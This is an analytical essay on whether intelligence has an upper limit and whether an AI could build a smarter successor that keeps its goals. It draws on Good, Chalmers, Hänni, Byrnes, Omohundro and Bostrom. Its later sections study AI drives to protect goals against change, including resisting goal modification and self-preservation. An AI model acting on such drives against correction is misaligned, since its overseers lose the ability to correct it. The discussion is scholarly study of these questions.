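# Whether intelligence is unbounded, and whether a mind can build a more capable successor that shares its goals

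## The two claims and what each one assumes

Writers on artificial intelligence often rely on two claims about minds in general. The first is that for any mind, a more intelligent one could exist. The second is that a mind can improve itself or build a successor, increasing its ability while keeping the same goals, and that the improved mind can then do the same again. People tend to assert the two together, because a long run of improvements is possible only if much smarter minds are possible. But either claim could be true without the other. Intelligence might have a limit, and a mind could still improve a long way towards it with its goals unchanged. Or there might always be a smarter possible mind, but at some point nobody could ever build it.

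"Intelligence" here means how well an agent, whether a person or a machine, achieves goals across many situations. The wording comes from Legg and Hutter, whose definition Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A program that plays superb chess and does nothing else scores low on this definition. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want for what it buys. A successor is an agent that another agent builds, or turns itself into, to act after it. An agent that turns itself into its successor, by rewriting its own program or rebuilding its own machinery, is self-modifying. The difference between self-modification and building a replacement matters little for most of what follows, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*,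 calls both "recursive self-improvement", a process in which each improved version helps to make the next. Ord deliberately uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

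In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in the step that Good left implicit. He argues that because people built the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can build. But it is a better designer than people are, so it can design a machine better than any they can build, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the second machine, and to the third.

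Good's argument assumes that a smarter mind is always possible and works out what follows, so it cannot prove that assumption. If some machine were already as good as a machine can be, it could not design a better one, however clever it was, and the step from a cleverer designer to a better design would fail.

Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations usually leave out that condition, though Gizmodo prints it. The worry about what the machine would want therefore dates back to the original argument.

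Chalmers also gives a more formal version. AI₁ is the first machine smarter than any human, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. The key premise is that each AIₙ, if nothing interferes, will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is better than itself by at least δ. By induction, there is then a system for every n, and enough steps of size δ lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers places about as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse. To ensure that the steps reach superintelligence, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, reaching it takes 49 generations.

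Retellings sometimes loosen the premise. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, describes each system as producing one that is "only slightly more capable". Small gains are enough if they never fall below some minimum size. Without that minimum, the induction still produces infinitely many machines, each better than the last, but their total improvement may be limited. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent gain, then 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. Even if that sequence continues forever, the machines never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting point.

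The argument depends, as Yampolskiy also notes, on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supports the thesis mainly by arguing that the difference between Alan Turing and an average human is fairly small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. Thorstad also objects that the comparison treats intelligence as if it were design ability, when plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes a similar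 point about learning, that people get better at a particular task much more easily than they get better at learning in general.

Chalmers partly answers the complaint about design ability. He proposes dropping the word "intelligence" and looking for any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, since a better programmer can write a still better one. The next step is to ask which other abilities rise along with it. This avoids switching between two notions, but someone still has to find evidence of a capacity whose gains continue over many generations.

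A machine that can build a more capable successor also might not do so. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to the process is a lack of motivation, either among people or among the machines, which might conclude that creating successors is not in their interests.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

Arguments in this area move between four statements, often without notice:

- Every mind has a possible superior.
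- Capability exceeds every level: name any level on the scale, and some possible mind lies above it.
- Something can build a superior to a given mind.
- That very mind can build the superior, and can give it the same goals.

Some small examples with numbers pull the first two apart. Suppose every possible mind has a score, and consider which scores occur.

| Scores that occur | Is there a best? | Do they pass every level? |
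|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 and 9 | Yes, 9 | No |
| 1 − 1/2ⁿ, that is 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … | No | No |
| The same scores, and also 1 itself | Yes, 1 | No |
| n, that is 1, 2, 3, … | No | Yes |

If the nth mind scores 1 − 1/2ⁿ, there is always a smarter mind, but no score reaches 1. Capability is unbounded only in the last row, where the scores eventually exceed any given level.

The top row has a counterpart in machines with a fixed amount of computation, because any finite set of scores has a highest member. The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in a conversation published as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*. There are only finitely many ways to arrange, say, 10⁴⁰ operations, so for any particular notion of "best", one arrangement is best, or several tie. Chess is a counterpart to the third row. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that chess has a perfect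 strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, and that real programs can keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

Whether scores are bounded also depends on the scale used. Hutter takes a chess program whose score I rises towards 1 and regrades it as 1/(1 − I), so that 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 become 2, 4 and 8. The new scale has no upper limit, although the quality of play is unchanged. Ord gives a more practical example, in which a system's accuracy climbs to 100 per cent while its average time between mistakes goes to infinity, so the same system's performance is bounded on one measure and unbounded on the other.

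Some changes of scale don't affect whether capability is bounded. Elo ratings in chess are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so, as Ord notes, the same progress can look linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of winning. But if strength grows without bound, so does its logarithm. No change of scale that preserves the order of minds can create or remove a best mind. The claim that every mind has a possible superior therefore requires only an order, while the claim that capability is unbounded requires a scale that somebody has a reason to prefer. Hutter thinks the original chess scale is the natural one, though he allows that a tiny edge might decide who wins among nearly perfect agents.

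All of this assumes that any two minds can be ranked against each other, and perhaps they can't. Suppose each mind has one score for proving theorems and another for diplomacy, and one mind surpasses another only if it does at least as well on both and better on at least one. If the only possible minds score (9, 2) and (2, 9), neither surpasses the other. There is then no maximum mind, meaning a mind at least as capable as every other, but both minds are maximal, meaning that nothing surpasses them. So no mind is the most intelligent, yet it is false that a smarter one could always exist. People who say that a smarter mind could always exist normally mean the stronger claim, that there are no maximal minds either.

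A more capable mind could also be possible in principle without anyone being able to build it. A perfect strategy exists for the board game Go, but Hutter doubts that the universe holds enough matter to build a machine that plays it. Builders may get stuck long before they run out of matter. Chalmers considers the possibility that small improvements lead to a local peak, a design that no small change makes better, though a designer might escape by switching to a very different design. Ord adds that a series of improvements may stall because of limitations in the AI that started it.

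A superior also doesn't have to come from a mind that shares its goals, or from a mind at all. Evolution had no foresight and no goals to pass on, yet it produced human intelligence. The two claims can also differ for a deliberate builder. Suppose a mind with a score of 5 wants to cure diseases and can find only two workable designs. One has a score of 6 and wants to win arguments, and the other has a score of 5 and wants to cure diseases. This mind can build a superior, and it can build something that shares its goals, but it can't build a superior that shares its goals.

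### The assumptions

Between them the two claims rest on five assumptions.

1. There is a meaningful ordering of minds. Some minds must count as better than others, and talk of unbounded capability needs the differences to have sizes too. Ord finds no agreement on either the ordering or the numbers. Armstrong, in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, works task by task: an AI is superhuman if it beats the best human at all or almost all tasks, and where no clear scale exists, as with art, most people would have to rank its work among the very best. That will do for comparing machines with humans. It is not much help with two machines that are both far beyond their human judges.

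2. There is room above any given mind. This fails outright in tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy and nobody can behave more intelligently than that, as Hutter observes. The real world is vastly richer, which makes the assumption more plausible without proving it. A single round of improvement needs only room above the mind that starts it.

3. Goals are separable from ability, so that a builder can raise one and leave the other alone. The usual ground for this is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

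4. The builder has the means to check a successor. Before it hands over, it has to be able to tell that the new design is more capable and that it has the right goals. This is awkward, since the builder is the less capable of the two. Everitt and colleagues list a close relative among the open problems of AI safety: how to make an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it.

5. Gains do not shrink to nothing. Strictly, what matters is their total. In Walsh's example each gain is half the one before, so a mind that starts at 1 and adds 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, never reaches 2. Ord considers gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These also dwindle towards zero, and yet their sum eventually passes every level, although it takes more than 12,000 rounds to add up to 10. The assumption should therefore read that the gains add up without limit.

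The claim that a smarter mind could always exist depends only on assumptions 1 and 2. The claim that a mind can make one improvement while keeping its goals depends on assumptions 1, 3 and 4, and on there being a little room for improvement. The claim that such improvements will carry a mind past any given level of intelligence also depends on assumption 5.

Neither claim assumes anything about how fast intelligence will increase. Thorstad's target, the "singularity hypothesis", is that self-improving machines will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and much of the dispute is about the word "quickly". In reply, Tom Davidson and a co-author separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one in *Rebooting the Singularity*, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. An argument that progress will be slow doesn't refute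 either of this section's two claims unless it also shows that the total gains are finite.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Informal argument is good at finding hidden premises, as Chalmers did with Good's argument, and it can make a premise more or less believable. But it can't estimate sizes well. For example, reflecting on Turing's work cannot show whether the fortieth generation gains 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

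A proof shows what follows from exact definitions, so its conclusion applies only where those definitions do. For example, Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proves that a machine working alone cannot design a more intelligent one, given a particular measure of intelligence and particular assumptions about what a designer knows of its design. Anyone who rejects the result has to dispute the measure or the assumptions.

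Physicists can calculate an upper limit on what a given amount of matter and energy can compute. This limit helps determine which minds anyone could build in this universe, but not which minds are possible in the abstract. It also does not by itself establish a limit on intelligence, since more computation helps only if the program uses it well.

A single clear experiment can refute the claim that no system ever improves another, but no experiment can show that improvement never stops. Thorstad cites a well-known model from 1960 that fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

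## The argument that there is always more to learn about thinking

Kaarel Hänni argues in the first six notes of *An Advent of Thought* (2025) that nobody can ever mostly answer the question "how should one think?". On this view, thinking is unlike tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy, and no mind would be as intelligent as a mind can be. Any mind, however advanced, would have more to learn about thinking than it had already learned, so nobody would ever build a finished superintelligence, a machine with no better ways of thinking left to find.

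Hänni argues that there is always more mathematics to do, and therefore always more to learn about how to do it. Learning how to think is, in Hänni's view, at least as hard as learning how to do mathematics.

### What an infinite endeavour is

Hänni calls a pursuit an infinite endeavour if there is always more progress to make, however much has been made already. Hänni's examples include mathematics, physics, writing novels, being funny and cooking mushroom pies. Building a house and proving one particular conjecture don't qualify, because people can finish them.

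The definition of an infinite pursuit has to exclude dull tasks that can go on forever. If a person is locked in a room and can achieve nothing each day except pressing a button, there are always more presses to come than the person has made. Hänni doesn't want to count this, and he offers two repairs. The first requires what remains to include "genuine novelty", which the thousandth press lacks. The second calls a pursuit infinite only if no fixed method that someone could write down in a finite time does even reasonably well at it. This rules out button-pressing, which has such a method. It matters a good deal which repair Hänni uses, although the two sound similar.

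He also compares progress to collecting pieces, each with a weight for its importance. Nobody can collect more than finitely many pieces in a finite time. In an infinite endeavour the weights add up to infinity, so any finite collection is a vanishingly small part of the whole. Hänni explicitly excludes cases where there are infinitely many pieces but their weights shrink so fast that the total is finite.

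The weights depend partly on the thinker who assigns them. In a comment on Hänni's notes, Mateusz Bagiński points out that a few axioms already generate endless consequences, most of which nobody would care about. Picking out the interesting ones takes a thinker with some taste, and taste changes as the thinker learns. Another commenter, Ishual, imagines a mind that has to prove a new theorem every time it sees the symbol "0". For that mind, many boring chores would be infinite endeavours. Whether a pursuit is infinite then depends partly on who is pursuing it, which is awkward for an argument that is supposed to cover every possible mind.

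### Whether mathematics is one

Hänni claims that the total importance of the theorems nobody has proved will always exceed that of the theorems people have proved. He says the same of undiscovered mathematical objects, ideas for proofs, and ways to organise mathematics. This is a stronger claim than that there are infinitely many theorems, which is trivially true because 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, and so on are all theorems.

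Hänni supports this mostly by asking readers to look at mathematics today, where far more seems left to understand than people have understood. He suggests that anyone who doubts this consider how the subject stood in 1900. He admits that he is asserting the point without much justification and that he is "far from content" with the justification he gives.

The historical record is some evidence for the argument, since mathematics shows no sign of running out, but it covers only a few thousand years and one species. It is also affected by selection. As Hänni observes in the fifth note, for another purpose, people are drawn to the places where they are still confused, because that is where there is work to do. Research mathematicians would therefore feel that most of mathematics was still undiscovered even if the total were finite.

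The answer also depends on what counts as mathematics. *Mo Putera's Shortform* includes a discussion of a problem solved by the AI model GPT-5.4 Pro. The mathematician Jared Lichtman described the solution as coming from "The Book", an imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs. One contributor to the discussion points out that mathematical research also involves inventing definitions and concepts. If that work counts, mathematics could continue even if every problem on a fixed list were solved, because each new concept brings new problems with it.

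Hänni considers letting the weights change as understanding grows, so that each generation decides again what is important. He would then make a weaker claim, for instance that an endeavour is never more than a third complete by the standards of the time. This seems to me a real retreat, because a standard that keeps rising can make any mind look unfinished, including one that has stopped improving.

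### From mathematics to thinking and technology

Hänni uses three rules to carry infinitude from one pursuit to another:

- If a pursuit is infinite, so is the question of how to go about it.
- If an infinite pursuit reduces "faithfully" to another one, so that success at the second would cheaply give success at the first, the second is infinite too.
- Any fairly large part of an infinite pursuit is infinite.

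Hänni argues that if mathematics is infinite, then so are the questions of how to do mathematics and how to think, since mathematical thinking is not a separate faculty. Ways of thinking, such as writing, textbooks and the scientific method, are a kind of technology, so technology is infinite too. Technology also leads back to mathematics, because many devices depend on mathematical ideas and because people invent and use mathematical objects much as they do devices. One can think about how mathematicians construct the real numbers from fractions or about what one can do with them, just as one can think about a laptop's circuits or simply type on it.

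This makes a loop, so the pursuits are either all infinite or all finite, as Hänni says. The loop doesn't show which, but it counts somewhat against believing that mathematics will never end while expecting a complete theory of intelligence.

The step from mathematics to how to do mathematics is the most convincing, because a new concept is usually also a new tool. A student new to linear algebra translates each problem back into familiar terms, but later thinks in vectors. How secure the step is depends on the definition of "infinite". If it means that no fixed method does well, the step is true by definition, as Hänni notes, but it must then be shown that no fixed method does well at mathematics. The sense that there will always be more interesting theorems doesn't show that. If "infinite" means endless novelty, the claim about mathematics is easier to believe, but whether one good method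 could keep producing that novelty is an open question.

The rule about faithful reductions has a different weakness, which is that Hänni isn't sure how to define "faithful". He added the word to exclude cases like a project that gives half its weight to mathematics and half to learning tic-tac-toe. Finishing that project would mean finishing mathematics, yet anyone can get halfway in an afternoon by learning tic-tac-toe. He says the main requirement for a definition is that it makes the rule true, so the rule can't prove anything by itself, and each application needs its own defence. For mathematics and thinking, the defence is that the two are so alike that it would be "super bizarre" for one to be infinitely easier to improve than the other. I find that plausible, but it shows only that thinking has an endless part, not how much that part matters for getting things done.

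### Why no superintelligence would be finished

Despite this variety, there might be a simple, general method for finding new ways to think. In a comment on the notes, Jonas Hallgren suggests that thinking about thinking, and thinking about that, might show the same patterns at each level, which people could then study. Hänni replies that the same question of how to think about an endlessly rich subject comes up again at every level. He compares making a concept to making a technology. People generalise from examples, borrow an analogy, or look for something to fill a role, and he sees no reason for one formula to cover all of this.

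Hänni argues that a machine with a simple fixed design will either get nowhere interesting without more computation than a galaxy could hold, or succeed by building so many new ways of thinking that knowing the original design is no longer enough to understand how it works. Specifying a thing is much easier than understanding it. A cube is easy to describe, for example, but it takes some thought to see that its 24 rotations match the 24 ways of rearranging four objects. Hänni is less sure about the strong form of his claim. Asked whether every simple, understandable system would fail to prove Fermat's Last Theorem with a galaxy's worth of computation, he answers "maybe".

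In his fifth note, he adds that confusion won't go away either. He pictures understanding as a blob growing in a space with very many dimensions. The outermost 5 per cent of a ball's radius holds about 14 per cent of its volume in three dimensions, but more than 99 per cent in a hundred. Any particular idea can end up deep inside the blob, where a thinker grasps it firmly, while most of what the thinker knows is still near the edge. The picture explains how steady progress and permanent confusion could go together, though it isn't evidence that they do.

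Hänni draws his conclusion about superintelligence in the sixth note, *thinking (ever better) will continue*. He thinks that advanced minds will mostly be doing, and enjoying, more thinking, with no point at which intelligence is finished developing. He rejects the common picture in which minds spend a period, perhaps 100,000 years, working things out and then a long era simply enjoying the results. He allows that an asteroid could end this development, that the universe may eventually run down, and that a burst of growth in intelligence might be followed by a long slow period. The argument doesn't establish how fast intelligence would grow, because a mind that learned one new trick every million years would also never be finished.

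### Endless novelty with a bounded score

Ishual's comments describe a game that separates learning from achievement. The game has an endless sequence of puzzles, each as new as the last, even to a player who has solved all the earlier ones. But the first puzzle earns 1/2 point, and each later puzzle earns half as much as the one before it.

| Puzzles solved | Total novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|
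| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.999999 |

Novelty grows without limit, but the score never reaches 1. A player who stops after ten puzzles scores less than a thousandth of a point below someone who plays forever. Anyone who stops can be beaten by somebody who solves one more puzzle, so the game fits the claim that each mind has a possible superior, but not the claim that capability exceeds every level. In Ishual's other version, a player who solves at least one puzzle gets one point in total. Even the weaker claim fails there, because nobody can do better than a player who has solved one.

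Hänni anticipated the general point. He says that whether an endeavour is infinite depends on how one measures it, and that mathematics may look finite to someone who wants just one theorem. Elsewhere, he maintains that no mind will ever get close to a ceiling at any rich thinking skill. He grants that a bounded score is the right measure for some purposes, and that a mind could then approach the best possible performance, but he adds that this doesn't feel very relevant. It seems very relevant to me if intelligence means achieving goals, because the goals determine the score.

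In Ishual's example, how much mathematics there seems to be depends on what a person wants it for. It seems finite to someone trying to secure the future in a conflict, because only so much of it helps to win, but infinite to someone who has already secured the future and wants to enjoy it.

Hänni's best answer is probably one he gives in another discussion, where he argues that the world around a growing mind will grow too, because it will consist largely of minds and what they make. New projects will become possible that nobody could have imagined. In such a world the points need not shrink, since inventors who compete with other inventors always have a use for the next idea. This is a good reason to expect no ceiling for minds with open-ended ambitions, but it doesn't apply to a mind that wants one modest thing and already has it.

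### One finite learner that finds the rest

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, also commenting on Hänni's notes, accepts that there are endless mathematics and endless thinking strategies to learn, including strategies for choosing strategies. But he thinks that a single finite and understandable learning algorithm can find all of them. He says that the human genome builds such an algorithm into the brain, and that it seems to work. He doubts that any mathematics is forever beyond humans, except for ordinary reasons such as having too few neurons to hold it all at once.

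Byrnes expects Hänni to reply that no learning algorithm is best for everything, and he agrees. Suppose a learner has twice seen A, then B, then C. Whether it should now expect C whenever it sees A and B depends on how regular its surroundings are and how harmful a mistake would be. A learning algorithm has many settings that govern such choices, and no combination is right everywhere. Byrnes thinks this hardly matters. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, became far better than any human even though nobody had found its ideal settings. If ideal settings had got it there in 20 million games instead of 40 million, he says, that would have saved about 12 hours of training.

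AlphaZero is an easy case for Byrnes's argument because its games had fixed rules and a clear winner, and its task didn't include judging which games were worth playing. A commenter called TAG objects that superhuman performance in some areas doesn't prove adequate performance in all of them. TAG also argues that it is premature to call the brain's learning algorithm understandable, since nobody has written it down.

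In his reply, Hänni concedes that making an approximate copy of a newborn's mind in software, and running it at 100 times human speed, is almost certainly a finite problem. But he denies that knowing the newborn's algorithm would amount to understanding how people learn. A newborn has no language, and much of later learning depends on language. Similarly, the laws of physics, run from a random start, may eventually produce galaxies and living things, but saying so doesn't explain how a galaxy forms.

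Hänni also thinks that Byrnes is asking the wrong question about mathematics. The question should be how quickly a system can prove things, because proving them eventually is too easy. A program that checks every possible string of symbols to see whether it is a valid proof will eventually prove every provable theorem, and nobody would call it intelligent. With 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, so in practice the program would never reach even quite short proofs.

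Byrnes and Hänni disagree about how much better one way of learning can be than another. In Byrnes's example, the gain is a single factor of two. Hänni suggests seeing new ideas as multipliers on computation. Multipliers compound, so twenty ideas that each halve the work make a thinker about a million times faster. Byrnes can answer that his algorithm would find those twenty ideas by itself. They would then be close to agreeing, and their remaining disagreement would be partly about where to draw the line between the algorithm and what it has learned.

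Hänni raises the same difficulty as an objection to his own argument. The present state of the universe can probably be specified finitely, and the universe goes on to do mathematics, so the objection concludes that a finite method already exists. He answers that anything that got far would keep reinventing its own ways of thinking, so he wouldn't call it a fixed method, but he admits that this notion could be more precise. Until it is, Byrnes's finite learner is a serious problem for the version of the argument that assumes there is no fixed method. Ishual points out that Hänni's first rule also implies that if "how should one do mathematics?" is a finite question, then mathematics is finite.

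The finite learner is a much weaker objection to the claim that a smarter mind is always possible. The same algorithm knows more after a thousand years than after a day, so the older copy is more capable unless what it learns stops being useful.

### Hypotheses that a mind cannot form

TAG also has an objection that applies to both sides. Byrnes compares his view to Bayesian reasoning, where a thinker spreads its belief over some hypotheses and shifts it as evidence comes in. With enough evidence, the initial spread hardly matters. TAG replies that this works only for hypotheses the thinker has considered. A chimpanzee could look at all the evidence and still never come up with general relativity.

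Suppose, for example, that a mind can form just two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair and that it always lands heads. In fact the coin alternates between heads and tails. The first tail rules out "always heads", so the mind becomes certain that the coin is fair. After a thousand tosses it is still certain, and it gives the next toss a 50 per cent chance of heads even though the pattern makes the result easy to predict. More tosses don't help, because the mind can't form the hypothesis that the coin alternates.

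TAG argues that people have to be able to conceive of something before they can notice that they don't understand it, and compares this to the eye's blind spot, which nobody sees. Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, would in principle get around this problem. TAG answers that no computer can carry it out, and that nobody knows whether every hypothesis can be expressed as a program.

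If minds do have gaps like this, a mind without a given gap could surpass one that has it, which supports the claim that minds could be more intelligent than ours. Two minds might also have different gaps, in which case neither would surpass the other. Such gaps would make self-improvement harder, since a mind can hardly set out to repair a fault it can't conceive of. But it might detect the fault indirectly, as people did with the blind spot in the eye. A mind that can't think of alternation might still notice that other predictors keep beating it. TAG's worry is strongest for a gap that every available mind shares, and evidence for such a gap would be very hard to find.

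### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that humans have any such gap. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. Part of his case comes from computing. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If the brain is such a computer, and understanding is something a program does, then a human can in principle understand whatever any other mind understands. Superior minds would differ from ours in speed and memory, and people can add to both with tools.

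Deutsch and Hänni agree that there is always more to discover, but they disagree about what this means for minds. Hänni thinks that getting further involves repeatedly becoming a different and better kind of thinker. Deutsch thinks that humans have already made the one jump that matters, and that everything after it is more knowledge.

The computing argument also has a gap, because being able to run a program isn't the same as understanding what it works out. A patient clerk with enough paper could carry out every step of a program that proves a theorem without understanding why the theorem is true. Deutsch therefore needs a separate reason to think that humans can always come to understand what they can compute. His reason is that anything beyond explanation would amount to magic. That might persuade someone that the world can be explained, but not that humans could always understand the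 explanation.

Even if Deutsch is right, his view rules out a smarter mind only on a measure that ignores speed and memory. A mind that needs an hour for what takes a human a century is far better at achieving goals, even if the human would eventually succeed.

### How much the argument can establish

In the opening of *An Advent of Thought* (2025), Hänni puts his typical confidence in each claim at 85 per cent or more, but warns that the claims are largely right or wrong together, so they are not independent reasons. In his replies to commenters, he gives 93 per cent to the overall picture, and would count it as right even if it held only for the next 10¹² years of thinking at the pace of 2024. He also says he could fall back on a weaker claim about "practically infinite" endeavours, which nobody could mostly finish in this universe, or even about ones that human researchers couldn't nearly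 finish in 1,000 years. These weaker versions may be all that matters for anyone planning around AI, but they don't establish that a smarter mind could always exist, because they allow for an eventual limit.

An informal argument can give someone who already thinks that mathematics is endless a good reason to think the same about thinking. But adding more examples of things left to learn can't show that intelligence is unbounded. That also requires specifying what counts as a mind, what it is trying to do and how long it has, and the answer can depend on each of these choices.

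Hänni discusses a case where somebody does make those choices, by asking which program, of all those up to some fixed length, works out a given amount of mathematics fastest. If any of them can do the job, one is fastest or several tie, as in Christiano's argument about a fixed amount of computation. Hänni objects that the winner wouldn't be at a ceiling, because it would soon rewrite its own way of thinking. It probably would, but its rewriting follows from the program it started as and whatever it encounters along the way, and no other program within the length limit does the job faster. A longer program might, so whether there is a best mind overall, and not just one for each length limit, depends on whether extra length keeps helping.

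## The argument that goals can be passed to a more capable successor

Even if a smarter mind is always possible, its goals may differ from those of the mind that builds it. The usual argument that goals can be passed on has two parts: that an agent has a reason to give its successor its own goals, and that goals and intelligence are separate enough for it to succeed.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

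The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated the drive to protect goals with a chess-playing robot. If the robot rewrites its own program, the change will affect everything it does from then on. A faster algorithm will improve its play forever, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself. But if the rewrite alters its goals, even slightly, it may behave badly forever as judged by its current goals, which are the only ones it has when it makes the decision.

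Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it leaves itself unchanged, and that it can replace itself with one of three successors.

| Choice | Expected chess wins |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 |
| Twice as capable, wants only chess | 2,000 |
| Ten times as capable, wants only checkers | 0 |
| Ten times as capable, divides its time equally between chess and checkers | 5,000 |

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro writes that a chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. That follows if the change brings no extra ability. If it does, the robot has to weigh the gain in ability against the change in goals. As Omohundro's point implies, the robot has no use for a successor that wants only checkers, however capable it is. But it should choose a successor that divides its time between the two games,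 despite its different goals, if that successor would win the most chess games. The argument therefore supports keeping goals only when other things are equal.

Omohundro allows three exceptions in the talk. An agent might have a peculiar goal about its own goals, which it can achieve only by changing them. It might delete part of a very long description of its goals to save storage, if it expects never to need that part. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter attacks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it. In his later paper, Omohundro also considers a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

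In each of these cases the change serves the agent's present goals, so the cases don't refute Omohundro's reasoning. But they make its conclusion less secure over many generations. An agent that keeps making reasonable bargains with stronger agents could end up with a successor that shares few of its original goals.

The argument also assumes some foresight. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a version in which the agent cares only about maximising its utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) and is intelligent enough to predict which actions would alter that function. An agent that fails to predict the alteration may make it despite having good reason to avoid it.

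### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro's argument relies only on means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because by the time the agent fails to take the means to that goal, it no longer has the goal.

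A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* tests the paper's argument with the example of a painter called Marian. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. According to Southan and his co-authors, she was never means-irrational. The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew her choice would prevent it.

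Southan replies in the same discussion that an agent can take its present goal into account and still regard a future failure as irrelevant if it won't have the goal by then. Another participant states the disagreement more precisely. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, and V_t the agent's values at that time. An agent might try to maximise the sum of V₀(s_t), scoring every future moment by its present values, or the sum of V_t(s_t), scoring each moment by the values it will have then. The first kind of agent protects its goals, but the second doesn't and would like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

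Southan accepts that AI systems might turn out to be of the V₀ kind, but he claims that means-rationality alone doesn't require it. This is a fair limit on an argument meant to cover every rational agent, though it matters less for an agent that builds a successor to get something done. Such an agent already judges the future by its present values, since otherwise it would have no reason to care what the successor achieves. Formal models of self-modification lead to a similar condition.

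### The orthogonality thesis

An agent can't pass a goal to a more intelligent successor if nothing that intelligent can have the goal. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, this should rarely be an obstacle, because almost any combination of intelligence level and final goal is logically possible. For example, a superintelligent agent could want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

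Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which lets him set aside whether some goals are unreasonable. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on any future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom admits some exceptions, since a very simple system may have too little memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

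Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, separates two forms of the thesis in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*. In the weak form, if it is feasible to work out how to achieve a goal, then some possible agent pursues it. In the strong form, such an agent also needn't be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, and under the strong form an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could work this out at least as well.

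Yudkowsky says it would count against the strong form of the thesis if working out which successor would pursue a given goal turned out to be especially hard for goals other than being nice. Using the strong form to prove that goals can be passed on would therefore be circular, because the strong form already includes that claim. The weak form avoids this problem, but it leaves open who can build the agent.

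Yudkowsky also supports the thesis with a version of Omohundro's argument. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A commenter objects that this shows only that agents will try to keep their preferences, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while keeping them. Omohundro's talk has an example of preferences that would hold an agent back. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be satisfied. Protecting those preferences would keep them stable but permanently handicap the traveller. Yudkowsky replies that he needs the thesis to hold only for agents without circular preferences, but the commenter suspects that high intelligence rules out other goals too, for reasons nobody has yet found.

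Christiano, also commenting on the article, thinks 99 per cent confidence in the thesis is much too high, even for agents half as efficient as the best. He suggests that a powerful agent may need constant effort to stop parts of itself from spreading at the expense of its overall goal, and that an agent with simpler values could need less of this effort. He doesn't think a small handicap would be disastrous. In his rough model of a race between two projects, a project that is 5 per cent less productive still has about a 48 per cent chance of winning.

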